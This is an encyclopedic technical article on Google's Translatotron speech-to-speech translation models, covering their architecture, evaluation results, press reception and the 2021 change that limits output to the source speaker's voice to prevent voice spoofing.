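# Google's Translatotron Models: Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation and the Safeguard Against Voice Spoofing

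## 2019: The first Translatotron and how it copied a voice

Translatotron is a series of three Google research models, from 2019, 2021 and 2023, that use a single neural network to turn speech in one language directly into speech in another. Most speech translation software transcribes the speech, translates the transcript and reads the result aloud in a stock voice. The 2019 model, which Google presented as an experiment, translated only from Spanish into English. It could also imitate a voice from a short recording, so the translation sounded somewhat like the original speaker. The recording could also be of someone else, and Google removed the option to use another person's voice from the second model because people could misuse it to fake speech.

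### Translation by cascade

Engineers call the conventional arrangement a cascade because each system's output becomes the next one's input. In *Introducing Translatotron*, Google's announcement of the model, Jia and Weiss (2019) describe the three usual parts: speech recognition transcribes the recording, machine translation translates the transcript, and text-to-speech synthesis reads the translation aloud. They acknowledge that the method has been very successful, and at the time it powered Google Translate and many other commercial products.

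Chaining speech recognition, text translation and speech synthesis has drawbacks. The steps run one after another, which takes time. With Google's Pixel Buds, 2017 earphones that relied on the Translate app on the wearer's phone, the process added a few seconds, enough to spoil a conversation (Synced, 2019). Errors also compound. If the recogniser mistakes one word for another, even a good translation system will translate the wrong word. And text doesn't record who was speaking or how, so the synthesiser has only the words to work from. In *Direct speech-to-speech translation with a sequence-to-sequence model*, the paper behind the announcement, Jia, Weiss and colleagues (2019) argued that a direct model could avoid all of these problems. Its input is the recording itself, so the speaker's voice, emotion and intonation are at least available to it. They also expected it to handle names better,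 since a name often needs no translation and the model could reproduce the sound.

Some cascades have only two parts: speech-to-text translation and speech synthesis. In *Sequence-to-Sequence Models Can Directly Translate Foreign Speech*, Chorowski, Jaitly and colleagues (2017) trained one network to translate speech in one language directly into text in another, without first transcribing the original. Google compared Translatotron with two-part cascades of this kind, a demanding baseline because they have one fewer step where errors can occur.

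The last merger, of translation with speech synthesis, is harder, partly because of the data it requires. A cascade can learn separately from transcribed recordings and translated texts, which are fairly easy to find. A direct model needs recordings of the same sentence in both languages, which are much scarcer.

The other reason is that speech gives a network a much longer sequence to process than text does. *Multimodal Machine Translation through Visuals and Speech* (2019) explains that raw audio consists of thousands of measurements per second, too many to process one at a time. Engineers therefore convert it into a spectrogram, which records how much energy each short frame of the recording contains at each frequency. The spectrogram is more compact but still long. *End-to-End Spoken Language Translation* (Guo, Haque and Verma, 2017) puts a sentence at hundreds of time steps, and a longer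 one at thousands, where its text might have ten or twenty words. A direct model has to learn which stretch of a long Spanish spectrogram corresponds to which stretch of a long English one, although the word order differs and nobody has marked the matches. Google's *Translatotron 2* (2021) still counted this among the first model's bottlenecks.

### How the model worked

The 2019 model handled a sentence in four steps:

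1. An encoder reads the Spanish spectrogram. It is a stack of eight layers of a recurrent network, a type that works through a sequence step by step while carrying a memory of what it has read. Each layer runs over the sentence both forwards and backwards, and the result is a series of internal representations of the speech.
2. An attention mechanism connects the encoder to the part that produces English. For each piece of output, it assigns a weight to every position in the encoded Spanish, so that the relevant stretch counts most. The model computes four such sets of weights in parallel.
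3. A decoder writes the English spectrogram, two frames at a time, using the attended Spanish and the frames it has already produced. Its design comes from Tacotron 2, a Google text-to-speech network.
4. A vocoder turns the finished spectrogram into audible sound. The team mostly used a quick, crude method named Griffin-Lim, and switched to a neural vocoder, WaveRNN, when listeners were to judge how natural the speech sounded.

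Attention was the hardest part to get working. The decoder receives its own previous output through a narrow channel, which Jia and colleagues cut to 32 values from the 256 in Tacotron 2. They found this critical for the model to learn attention at all. Presumably a decoder that receives less of its previous output has to rely more on the Spanish input.

The narrow channel was not enough, so during training the team attached two more decoders to the encoder, one to predict the phonemes of the Spanish sentence and the other to predict those of its English translation. A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes words, such as the first sound in "hat". When these auxiliary decoders made mistakes, the training process adjusted the encoder too, which pushed it to represent what the speaker was saying as well as what the recording sounded like. The model did not use the auxiliary decoders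 after training.

The word "direct" describes only how the model runs, since its training used transcripts in both languages. Even the English speech it learned to produce was generated from text, at least in the main translation experiments. The team had a text-to-speech system read the written translations in one female voice, because a single clean voice is easier to learn than many human voices.

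### What the translation tests found

The team trained and tested on two sets of Spanish-English pairs. Google's "conversational" set contains 979,000 pairs, with 1,400 hours of Spanish read aloud by paid volunteers. The Fisher set contains about 120,000 pairs from real telephone conversations, with 127 hours of Spanish, and is harder because the speech is informal and unplanned.

The team measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much a translation's words overlap with those of a reference translation. BLEU works on text, so they first transcribed the English output with a speech recogniser. The recogniser's mistakes lower the score, and even the reference English speech scored only 74.7 on the conversational set. The two columns below are not comparable with each other because the Fisher set has four reference translations per sentence and the conversational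 set has one.

| System | BLEU, conversational | BLEU, Fisher test set |
|---|---|---|
| Translatotron, no phoneme decoders | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With Spanish phonemes only | 42.2 | 7.2 |
| With English phonemes only | 42.6 | 20.8 |
| With both | 42.7 | 25.6 |
| With both, encoder pre-trained on speech-to-text translation | – | 31.1 |
| Two-part cascade | 48.7 | 41.4 |
| Reference English speech | 74.7 | 85.3 |

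Without the phoneme decoders, the model could translate only "hola" and some other common phrases. Much of the time it produced nonsense syllables in the right voice that could be unrelated to the Spanish, because it had learned to make speech sounds without learning to attend to its input. Adding either phoneme decoder fixed this on the conversational set. With less data, the model depended more on written language. On the smaller Fisher set it needed both decoders, and it gained another 5.5 points when the team first trained most of the encoder to translate speech into text.

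Jia and colleagues described the direct model's results as slightly worse than the cascade's. That is fair for the 6-point gap on the conversational set but generous for the 10.3-point gap on Fisher, where the best direct model reached about three quarters of the cascade's score. The Fisher set is both smaller and more spontaneous, so the experiment doesn't show which difference hurt the direct model more.

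Listeners also rated how natural the speech sounded from 1 to 5, and these ratings were averaged into a mean opinion score (MOS). Translatotron with the neural vocoder scored 4.08 on the conversational set, against 4.32 for the cascade, and 3.69 on Fisher, against 4.09. Part of the difference came from the kinds of mistakes each system made. Translatotron sometimes carried Spanish pronunciation into English, particularly in names, so that "Dan" sounded like "Dahn". It reproduced a speaker's hesitant "eh", which the cascade dropped. It kept the name "Guillermo", which the cascade changed to "William", but it translated a word meaning "tickets" as "passages", apparently because that was closer to the sound of the Spanish.

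Google claimed that direct translation was faster and offered "better handling" of names. In these examples, the model did tend to leave names untranslated, but it also mispronounced them, so the claim about names is at best partly right. A single network is plausibly faster because it has less to compute than two or three in a row, but the paper contains no timings.

### Copying the speaker's voice

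In the tests described so far, the model always spoke in the same female voice. To make it use other voices, the team added a speaker encoder, a separately trained network that reduces a sample of someone's speech to a short list of numbers called a speaker embedding. Jia, Zhang and colleagues had developed the technique at Google in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018). They used it to make a text-to-speech system speak in the voices of people who were not in its training data, given only seconds of their speech.

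A speaker encoder is trained on speaker verification, the task of checking whether a recording comes from a particular person. To do this well, the network must produce numbers that stay much the same when one person says different things but change when somebody else speaks. Training needs only recordings labeled by speaker, not transcripts, so it can use very large collections. Translatotron's encoder was trained on recordings from 851,000 speakers of eight languages, including Spanish and English.

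The speaker encoder produces an embedding of 256 numbers. A further layer, trained with the translation network, reduces these to 16 before they reach the decoder. The team found this reduction critical for handling Spanish speakers who were not in the training data. It also leaves little room for information about the words in the sample.

The ideal data for teaching the decoder to use the embedding would have been recordings of bilingual people saying each sentence in both languages. Google had no such recordings. In every pair, one person read the Spanish and another read the English, so the team trained the model with embeddings of the English speaker's voice. For example, if Ana read a sentence in Spanish and Beth read its translation, the model received Ana's recording and an embedding of Beth's voice, and its target was Beth's recording. From 606,000 such pairs, it learned to produce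 the translation in whatever voice the embedding described. After training, the team gave the model an embedding of Ana's voice instead, hoping it would produce the English in her voice.

Translatotron takes the speech to translate and the voice to imitate as separate inputs, and nothing requires them to come from the same person. Google later came to see this as a danger.

To test how well the model copied voices, the team gave it three kinds of voice sample: one from the Spanish speaker, one from the English speaker who had read the reference translation, and a random recording in English. Listeners rated how natural the output sounded and how similar it was to the voice in the sample, again from 1 to 5.

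| Voice sample | BLEU | Naturalness (MOS) | Similarity (MOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish source speaker | 33.6 | 3.07 ± 0.08 | 1.85 ± 0.06 |
| English speaker of the reference translation | 36.2 | 3.15 ± 0.08 | 3.30 ± 0.09 |
| Random English recording | 35.4 | 3.08 ± 0.08 | 3.24 ± 0.08 |
| Reference human speech | 59.9 | 4.10 ± 0.06 | – |

The second row is a check rather than a realistic use, because the sample is the same recording the model is supposed to produce, and its embedding might contain some of the words. Using a random recording removes that possibility, and the scores barely change.

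The first Translatotron copied the voices of English speakers better than those of the Spanish speakers it was translating. When it tried to preserve the Spanish speaker's voice, which was the purpose of the feature, it earned a similarity score of 1.85, near the bottom of the scale. When it received the voice of an arbitrary English speaker instead, it earned a mediocre 3.24.

Jia and colleagues attributed the difference to training. The decoder had received only embeddings of English speech, and what it learned from them did not carry over well to embeddings of Spanish speech. The small loss in BLEU when the sample was Spanish fits this account. They suggested changes to training that might help, such as penalising the speaker encoder for encoding information about which language a person is speaking.

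Some of the gap may come from the listeners. In the first row they compared English output with a Spanish sample, while in the other rows both were in English. It is hard to judge whether two voices match when the languages differ, a difficulty the paper acknowledges. Recordings of bilingual people would have helped here too. If listeners gave a real person speaking both languages only a 3, for example, 1.85 would look less bad. Without such a control, the table cannot show how much of the shortfall was due to the model.

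Translation was also worse, with all three BLEU scores well below the 42.7 that the model reached with a single synthetic voice. The human recordings were noisier and fewer, a range of voices is harder to produce than one, and the recogniser used to compute the scores made more errors on them.

### Announcement and reception

Jia and Weiss wrote in their announcement that Translatotron could "retain the original speaker's vocal characteristics" and included audio clips in which it did so, but they left out the similarity scores. They also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, Translatotron was the first end-to-end model to translate speech directly into speech.

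The research paper is more careful because it cites a predecessor. In 2017 Guo and colleagues, then at Stanford University, built a direct model as a course project. Like Translatotron, it converted one spectrogram into another using an encoder, attention and a decoder. But its vocabulary was 100 words, which twelve people had recorded one at a time in some or all of four languages, and the researchers spliced these recordings into sentences. Their hardest reported test used phrases of two or three words from an unfamiliar speaker. Translatotron was the first to attempt the task on natural speech at a large scale, a narrower distinction than Google's announcement gave it.

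The trade press mostly repeated the larger claim and responded warmly to the voice. TechCrunch's *Google's Translatotron converts one spoken language to another, no text involved* mentioned the Babel fish, the translating creature in Douglas Adams's novels, and considered the speaker's tone and cadence too valuable to give up for accuracy. MIT Technology Review said that "you can sort of hear" the original speaker. Engadget's *Google's Translatotron can translate speech in the speaker's voice* (2019) described the output as "a bit robotic" but said it kept some elements of the voice. TNW's *Google's new AI can help you speak another language in your own* (2019) suggested using the system to dub film and television.

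On the technology site OSnews, the translator who posted the news about Translatotron admitted to feeling "less and less job-secure every time Google I/O rolls around", referring to Google's yearly developer conference. Readers who had listened to the samples were reassuring. One called the technology impressive but said most of the translations were nowhere near acceptable. Industry analyst Holger Mueller predicted in SiliconANGLE's *Google announces Translatotron tool for translating speech in the speaker's original voice* (2019) that children would soon ask why they should bother to learn a foreign language.

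Hardly anyone brought up impersonation. The announcement, the paper and the press reports above don't mention it. Tambini, in *Google's Translatotron AI could translate languages into your own voice*, calls the idea of hearing oneself speak a foreign language "spooky" but goes no further. A commenter on the language blog Languagehat did notice that one might now put different people's voices on the same speech, like masks, and looked forward to trying it.

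On 22 May, The Batch (2019), a machine-learning newsletter, covered Translatotron and said it produced a "rough facsimile" of the speaker's voice. The same issue, *Face Recognition Sparks Revolt, Deepfakes Find Their Voice, Retail Embraces AI*, also carried a warning about synthetic speech, prompted by a convincing imitation of the podcaster Joe Rogan, but did not connect it to Translatotron. Dessa, the Toronto company behind the imitation, was withholding its model for fear of misuse.

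In a blog post on 21 May, the developer El Bruno (2019) called Translatotron amazing but also "scary if you think on Fake Voice scenarios". Two years later, MultiLingual's *Google Presents Updated S2ST Model, Mitigates Deepfake Potential* reported that some people had feared deepfakes from the 2019 model, but did not name them.

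## 2021: How Translatotron 2 closed most of the quality gap

Google announced Translatotron 2 in September 2021. The new model could no longer speak in other people's voices, but the team's first aim was to improve translation, because the 2019 model trailed the cascade by a wide margin. In the paper *Translatotron 2*, the team traced the 2019 model's weaknesses to three faults.

The phoneme decoders helped the 2019 model only indirectly. While learning to predict English phonemes, they also learned which stretch of Spanish each one came from, but the speech-producing part of the network had its own attention and could not use those matches. That attention had to match one very long spectrogram to another, which is harder than matching phonemes to a spectrogram. It also determined what the model would output next, and when it failed, the speech contained babbling or long pauses. The team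 judged the 2019 model not yet practical for production.

### How the new model worked

Translatotron 2 has an encoder, a phoneme decoder and a speech synthesizer, with a single attention mechanism connecting them. Suppose someone takes one second to say "vino tinto" (red wine):

1. The encoder reads the Spanish spectrogram, which has about 100 frames, and shortens it to about 25 positions. It is a Conformer, a network that combines attention, which relates distant parts of a recording, with convolution, which picks out local patterns.
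2. The phoneme decoder produces the English translation one phoneme at a time. "Red wine" has six. For each of them, the attention mechanism weights the 25 positions afresh. Ideally "tinto" counts most during the three phonemes of "red", and "vino" during the three of "wine".
3. The synthesizer receives two things for each phoneme: the decoder's internal state and the attention mechanism's summary of the matching Spanish audio. From these it predicts how long the phoneme should last, perhaps 60 milliseconds for the "r" and 150 for the vowel after it.
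4. The synthesizer stretches the sequence to fit those durations and turns it into a spectrogram, which a vocoder makes audible.

The attention mechanism now makes six matches, whereas the 2019 model had to make a new one for every two frames of English. The synthesizer processes the phonemes in order and sets their lengths in advance, so it is unlikely to babble or stall.

Nachmani, Levkovitch and colleagues, in *Translatotron 3*, the 2023 paper on the next model, write out what Translatotron 2 minimises in training:

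L = L_spec + λ_dur · L_dur + λ_phn · L_phn

L_spec measures how far the predicted spectrogram is from the target. L_phn penalises the decoder for giving the correct phonemes a low probability. L_dur is (T − Σdᵢ)², where T is the number of frames in the target speech and dᵢ is the predicted duration of phoneme i. Because L_dur depends only on the total duration, nobody has to label how long each phoneme lasts. The λs are weights, and Google gave the phoneme term ten times the weight of the other two.

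Translatotron 2 predicts phonemes every time it translates, whereas the 2019 model needed them only in training. A string of phonemes is close to a written sentence, so Google's description of the model as working without intermediate text means that no written text passes between separate systems. The synthesizer uses the decoder's internal state from just before the decoder predicts a phoneme, and also has access to the original audio. All the parts train together, so training can use errors in the final speech to adjust the decoder and the encoder too.

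Researchers disagree about whether this counts as direct translation. Inaguma, Popuri and colleagues (2022) note in *UnitY*, their paper on a rival model from Meta, that some define a direct model as one with no intermediate text representation, while Google's definition requires only that the model predict the target spectrogram. They use a looser definition, based mainly on training the whole network jointly.

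### What the tests found

The team reused the two Spanish-English datasets from 2019. They retrained the first Translatotron and scored every system with a newer speech recogniser, so the BLEU scores below are higher than the 2019 ones.

The researchers also measured babbling and long pauses with the unaligned duration ratio. Software matches the words of a transcript to the moments when they are spoken in the recording. The ratio is the percentage of the recording taken up by stretches of more than a second that match no words, so a lower ratio is better.

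| System | Conversational: BLEU | Naturalness (MOS) | Unaligned (%) | Fisher: BLEU | Naturalness (MOS) | Unaligned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Translatotron | 50.4 | 4.15 | 0.69 | 26.9 | 3.70 | 0.48 |
| Translatotron 2 | 55.6 | 4.21 | 0.16 | 42.4 | 3.98 | 0.07 |
| Translatotron 2, with joined examples | 55.1 | 4.19 | 0.13 | 42.9 | 3.79 | 0.14 |
| Two-part cascade | 58.8 | 4.31 | 0.21 | 43.3 | 4.04 | 0.13 |
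| Reference English speech (synthetic) | 81.9 | 3.37 | 0.43 | 88.6 | 3.95 | 0.07 |

The "joined examples" are extra training data made by splicing pairs of recordings together. The gap to the cascade on Fisher fell from 16.4 points (43.3 − 26.9) to 0.9 without them and to 0.4 (43.3 − 42.9) with them.

On the conversational set, the paper reports that the gap fell from 8.4 points to 3.7. The second figure is for the model trained on joined examples. The plain model did slightly better, with a gap of 3.2 points. The redesign closed about 95% of the gap on Fisher and about 60% on the conversational set.

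The Fisher result is less dramatic than it looks. The retrained baseline scored 26.9, below the 31.1 that the 2019 model reached with a pre-trained encoder. That earlier model trailed the cascade by about 10 points. The model that came within 0.4 points of the cascade also scored lower for naturalness than the plain model, 3.79 against 3.98.

Naturalness improved clearly on Fisher. On the conversational set, the difference between 4.15 and 4.21 is within the margin of error. Both models sounded better than the speech they were trained on, because the team had produced that speech with a crude vocoder and used a better one for the models' output in the listening test.

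The unaligned share of the output fell to about a seventh of its former level on Fisher and a quarter on the conversational set, below the cascade's share on both. It was under 1% even for the first model, although a single long stretch of babbling can ruin a sentence.

These tests used only synthetic target speech in one female voice, so they do not show how well the model would learn from human speakers with varied voices and recording conditions. The conversational set is proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat that half of the experiment. The paper also reports no timings, so it does not test the supposed speed advantage of direct translation.

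### What made the difference

In another experiment, the team trained one model to translate French, German, Spanish and Catalan into English, using 476 hours of recordings. The model had to infer the input language from the speech (Jia and Ramanovich, 2021, *High-Quality, Robust and Responsible Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation*). The team then swapped individual components to see which ones mattered. One of these was SpecAugment, a training technique that hides random blocks of the input spectrogram so that the network cannot depend on any single detail.

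| BLEU, translation into English | French | German | Spanish | Catalan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translatotron 2 | 27.0 | 18.8 | 27.7 | 22.5 |
| Without SpecAugment | 25.9 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 21.8 |
| With a recurrent encoder | 26.4 | 18.1 | 26.4 | 21.8 |
| With a different synthesizer | 26.9 | 18.3 | 27.0 | 22.0 |
| First Translatotron, with SpecAugment | 17.7 | 9.9 | 17.7 | 13.1 |
| With the new encoder | 18.9 | 10.8 | 18.8 | 13.9 |
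| With the new synthesizer | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Speech-to-text translation | 27.0 | 18.9 | 28.0 | 23.9 |

Translatotron 2 scored 9.4 points higher than its predecessor on average and came close to a model that only had to produce text. Replacing any single component lowered its score by less than 2 points. Adding the new encoder to the original Translatotron was not enough to fix its poor quality, and adding the new synthesizer left it barely working, presumably because the synthesizer works by stretching a sequence of phonemes, which the original model didn't provide.

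The team concluded that the improvement came mainly from the overall layout. The evidence supports that, but it doesn't show which feature mattered most. For example, the team did not test a version with separate attention for the synthesizer, or one that cut the link from the phoneme decoder.

Inaguma and colleagues at Meta built two spectrogram models with Conformer encoders and trained them on Fisher. One produced speech in a single stage and scored 43.8. The other, an improved version of Translatotron 2 that predicted phonemes first, scored 50.8. This is good evidence for predicting the content before the sound. But Meta's single-stage model also scored higher than Google's 42.4 for Translatotron 2, so careful training probably matters a good deal too. The two companies used different recognisers for scoring, so small differences between their results are unreliable.

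Google's team also tried a synthesizer that produces all the frames at once, which could make the model much faster. On the conversational set, BLEU fell by only 1.1 points, but naturalness fell from 4.21 to 3.61.

### How it compared with other systems

Google compared Translatotron 2 with its 2019 cascade, which it scored again but did not rebuild, so only Translatotron 2 benefited from two more years of progress in speech encoders. When Inaguma and colleagues built a cascade with a Conformer, it scored 48.3 on Fisher, 5 points above Google's. Their direct models still beat it, with 50.8 for the improved Translatotron 2 and 51.4 for UnitY. Google was therefore right that direct translation could match a cascade on this dataset, but the cascade it used for comparison was too weak to show this.

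Google soon ran a fairer test, described in *CVSS Corpus and Massively Multilingual Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Jia, Ramanovich and colleagues, 2022). It compared both Translatotrons with a new cascade on CVSS, a public dataset of speech in 21 languages with English translations. The cascade's translation half used the same encoder and decoder design as Translatotron 2, but the cascade's synthesizer had the advantage of training on high-quality recordings that the direct models never received.

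| BLEU on CVSS, single English voice | Spanish | Average of French, German, Catalan and Spanish | Average of all 21 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Translatotron | 14.1 | 11.9 | 3.4 |
| Translatotron 2 | 30.1 | 25.4 | 8.7 |
| Google's cascade | 33.3 | 28.8 | 10.6 |
| UnitY (scored by Meta) | 32.3 | 29.0 | 12.0 |

Translatotron 2 more than doubled its predecessor's Spanish score but trailed the cascade by about 3 points. Its speech sounded about as natural as the cascade's, with a rating of 4.61 against 4.64. The averages over 21 languages are low because some languages had hardly any training data. Japanese, for example, had 1.3 hours of speech and scored 0.5.

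Later papers sometimes misquote these results. Nachmani and colleagues list 25.4 for Translatotron 2, 28.8 for the cascade and 29.0 for UnitY as Spanish-to-English scores, but these are the averages across four languages. Their 19.8 for the first Translatotron is a Spanish-to-English score, but it comes from the version of CVSS with cloned voices. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) also lists the 25.4 beside a Spanish-to-English score.

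BLEU can also fail to reflect a direct model's strengths. In one German sentence about Mogadishu, the cascade spelled the city's name "UgoDIShu", and its synthesizer read part of it letter by letter. Translatotron 2 roughly copied the sound of the original. The speech recogniser transcribed this as "bogodisu", which lowered the score, but Jia and colleagues report that people could understand it.

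UnitY kept Translatotron 2's approach of working out the content before producing the sound. It predicts pieces of written words instead of phonemes, then codes from a fixed set of short sounds instead of a spectrogram. This made it 2.5 times as fast as Meta's improved Translatotron 2. Using written words also let Meta pretrain the decoder on large amounts of ordinary text. With such pretraining, UnitY averaged 24.5 across the 21 languages, compared with 22.0 for Google's best version of Translatotron 2, which had also learned from extra speech and text. On Spanish, the two scored almost the same, at 37.2 and 37.1.

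Google tested Translatotron 2 only on translation into English, which is also the only direction CVSS covers. *CVSS-X* (2026) extended the dataset in the other direction, from English into 28 languages.

Researchers still use Translatotron 2 as a baseline, but it is no longer competitive. In *SLM-S2ST* (2025), a direct model built on a language model beat it by roughly 10 to 19 points in each of three comparisons on CVSS, though the systems may have been trained on different data.

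It is still unclear whether direct models or cascades are better. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds on ten languages and found no overall winner. The direct models they tested were versions of Meta's SeamlessM4T and Alibaba's Qwen-Omni, which are much larger than the Translatotrons. The best and worst systems were within a few points of each other on translation quality but more than 30% apart on naturalness and on preserving the speaker's voice.

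In other work, whether cascades or direct models do better depends on the task. Cascades did best in a 2025 competition in simultaneous translation, where the system starts translating before the speaker has finished, and *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) cites that result as the reason for entering one the following year. For Nigerian languages, *NaijaS2ST* (2026) found that both the best direct model and Google's Gemini 3.1 beat a cascade of speech recognition and translation when the output was text.

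## 2021: Limiting the model to the source speaker's voice

The 2019 model had a separate input for the voice, so a user could speak a Spanish sentence, add a clip of someone else, and get the English translation in that person's voice. A stored speaker embedding of the person could replace the clip. Jia and Ramanovich call this capability powerful, but write that people could misuse it "to spoof audio with arbitrary content, which posed a concern for production deployment".

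### Evidence that cloned speech could pass as real

*Translatotron 2* supported this concern with results from ASVspoof 2019, a competition to detect fake speech. The organisers gathered fakes from 17 speech synthesis and voice conversion systems. One, labelled A10, was the text-to-speech system that Jia, Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. It imitated voices with the same kind of speaker encoder as the first Translatotron.

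In *ASVspoof 2019*, Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019) tested the fakes on a speaker verification system and on two programs built to detect synthetic speech. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system is equally likely to accept a fake or reject a genuine input. For speaker verification, that means accepting an impostor or rejecting the real person. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%.

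| Equal error rate (%) | Human impostors | A10 (WaveRNN vocoder) | A11 (same system, Griffin-Lim vocoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification | 2.48 | 57.73 | 59.64 |
| First fake-speech detector | – | 15.16 | 0.08 |
| Second fake-speech detector | – | 18.97 | 0.12 |

An error rate above 50% means the fakes tended to match the stored voice better than the person's own recordings did. A10 also fooled people. The researchers asked 1,145 listeners to imagine working in a bank's call centre and judge whether a voice was human and whether it matched an earlier recording of the customer. A10's fakes did not differ significantly from genuine recordings in similarity (p = 0.81) and differed only marginally in quality (p = 0.012).

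The choice of vocoder greatly affected how easily the output could be detected. With Griffin-Lim, the same system still defeated speaker verification, but the detectors caught nearly all of its output and listeners spotted it much more easily. The first Translatotron could use either vocoder.

The Translatotron 2 team cited these results to show that such speech was challenging to detect, which was true for the two detectors above. Both were baselines built by the organisers, and their training data did not include A10. The competitors did better, according to a second paper titled *ASVspoof 2019*. In it, Todisco, Wang and colleagues (2019) report that the best of 48 entries had an error rate of 0.22% across all the attacks, although only seven entries got below 5%. They still found A10 among the harder attacks and suggested that its use of speaker verification technology might be one reason,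 in which case progress in recognising voices also helps people who want to imitate them.

A10 also imitated voices better than Translatotron. The makers of the fakes had 200 clean English recordings of each target speaker for training, whereas Translatotron worked from a short clip of an unfamiliar speaker and scored at most about 3.3 out of 5 for similarity. The competition is better evidence of how the technique was developing than of what the 2019 model could do.

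### Moving the cloning into training

Google could not simply delete the speaker encoder and retrain the model on its old human recordings. Different people had read the two languages, so nothing in the Spanish audio indicated which voice the model should produce. Still lacking recordings of bilingual speakers, the team used a voice-cloning system to make the English half of each pair:

1. The team takes a Spanish recording, for example Ana's, and its written English translation.
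2. A text-to-speech system receives the English text and an embedding of Ana's voice, and reads the text aloud in an imitation of her.
3. The translation model trains on the pair, with Ana's Spanish as the input and the imitation as the target. It receives no embedding or label that identifies her.
4. After training, a user supplies only the recording to translate. The model has to work out both the words and the voice from that recording.

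In training, the target voice always resembles the input voice, so the model learns to keep the input voice in its output. To encourage this, the team enlarged the encoder's output from 144 to 256 numbers per position, leaving more room for details of the voice. They also narrowed the channel through which the synthesizer receives its own previous output, from 128 values to 16, so that the synthesizer would rely on the encoder for the voice.

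Google therefore clones voices only while preparing the training data. The finished model has no separate input for a voice and, as Jia and Ramanovich put it, "cannot be directed to reproduce non-source voices". They add that the method also works on the first Translatotron, so the restriction doesn't depend on the new architecture.

The team also claimed that the method better protects speakers' privacy, though they did not measure this. They were probably reasoning that a speaker embedding can identify a person. A service built on the 2019 design would compute one for every voice it copied, and could store or leak it. Translatotron 2 never creates a separate embedding, but its output still carries information about who was speaking. When the team ran 100 examples through a speaker encoder, each translation tended to match its own source speaker better than the other speakers. Someone with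 such an encoder could presumably still link a translation to a speaker.

### How closely the voices matched

The team applied the method to the conversational dataset and trained both Translatotrons on it. Listeners then compared the English output with the Spanish recordings.

| System | BLEU | Naturalness (MOS) | Similarity (MOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translatotron 2 | 57.3 | 3.24 | 2.33 |
| First Translatotron, retrained | 48.5 | 2.55 | 2.30 |
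| Synthetic training targets | 81.3 | 3.40 | 2.55 |
| First Translatotron, 2019 version | 33.6 | 3.07 | 1.85 |

The BLEU scores in the last row are not comparable with the others because the team had switched to a newer speech recogniser. *Translatotron 2* lists a BLEU score of 36.2 and a naturalness rating of 3.15 in that row, but both come from the 2019 test in which the model copied an English speaker. The table above instead gives the figures for the Spanish speakers, because the 1.85 also comes from them.

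The two retrained models copied voices equally well, since the difference between 2.33 and 2.30 is well within the margin of error. Both scored higher than the 2019 version, so the restriction did not reduce voice preservation. The new architecture improved translation and naturalness, but apparently not similarity to the speaker's voice.

A similarity of 2.33 is still low on a scale from 1 to 5. The models learned from imitations that scored only 2.55, so they were unlikely to do better. On the page *Audio samples from "Translatotron 2"*, Jia, Ramanovich and colleagues note that the cloning system sometimes failed to transfer a voice, and that the translation models then made similar mistakes. In one sample, the imitation had the wrong gender, but Translatotron 2 produced the right one.

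As in 2019, some of the shortfall probably came from how listeners judged the voices. A few said they gave low ratings only because the languages differed. Results from the later CVSS dataset, which Google made with a similar cloning system, partly support this explanation. Jia and colleagues report that listeners rated the system's imitations 3.00 when the sample and the output were both in English, but 2.35 when the sample was in another language. A speaker encoder gave the two cases almost the same scores, 0.64 and 0.65, which suggests that the voices matched about equally well and that the change of language lowered the listeners' ratings.

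Speaker encoders do not measure voice similarity very reliably, however. In another of the team's tests, an encoder scored the first Translatotron's voices higher, while listeners preferred Translatotron 2's. After listening to the samples, the team concluded that the encoder was also responding to echo and noise in the recordings.

### Recordings with two speakers

A model for translating conversations has to give each speaker the right voice. A conventional system might first divide the recording by speaker, but the team wanted Translatotron 2 to handle the whole recording at once. They therefore used ConcatAug, their technique of training on joined examples, which had already raised the translation score on the Fisher set. In the voice experiment, joined examples made up half of the training data.

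To test the result, the team joined recordings of two people and had the models translate the combined audio. Listeners compared the first and last 1.6 seconds of each translation with the voices of both original speakers. If a model preserves each speaker's voice, the opening should sound like the first speaker and the ending should sound like the second.

| Similarity (MOS) | Opening, first speaker | Opening, second speaker | Ending, first speaker | Ending, second speaker |
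|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translatotron 2 | 2.22 | 2.04 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
| With ConcatAug | 2.44 | 1.76 | 1.82 | 2.51 |
| First Translatotron | 1.87 | 2.06 | 1.90 | 2.05 |
| With ConcatAug | 2.18 | 1.93 | 1.71 | 2.35 |
| Synthetic reference | 2.58 | 1.83 | 1.62 | 2.44 |

Without ConcatAug, the ending of Translatotron 2's output sounded slightly more like the wrong speaker than the right one. With ConcatAug, correct matches scored 2.44 and 2.51 and incorrect ones 1.76 and 1.82, about as clear a separation as in the synthetic reference. The team reports that the voice changed instantly at the sentence boundary.

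The team inferred that the models without ConcatAug had imitated both speakers at once. In their notes on the audio samples, however, they wrote that the output was typically in one speaker's voice throughout. Either behavior would produce similar averages in the table. In both cases, some of one person's words come out in a voice that isn't theirs, so ConcatAug matters for limiting the model to the source speaker's voice as well as for the quality of translated conversations.

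When only one person was speaking, training on the joined recordings lowered Translatotron 2's naturalness score from 3.24 to 2.94 and its similarity score from 2.33 to 2.12, perhaps because those recordings contain abrupt changes in volume and background noise. The test with multiple speakers was also easier than a real conversation, since the speakers never interrupted each other or talked at the same time.

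### What the restriction does and does not prevent

The appendices to the Translatotron 2 paper contain model settings and measurements of the speaker encoder, but no adversarial test, in which someone tries to make the model speak in a voice of their choosing. No later study appears to have run such a test. The assessment below is therefore based on the model's design.

The restriction addresses the misuse Google described. A user who speaks into Translatotron 2 gets a translation in an imitation of their own voice. To make a politician appear to announce a resignation in English, a forger would first need a Spanish recording of the politician announcing it. If no such recording exists, the forger has to do the hard part of the forgery, faking the recording, without the translation model.

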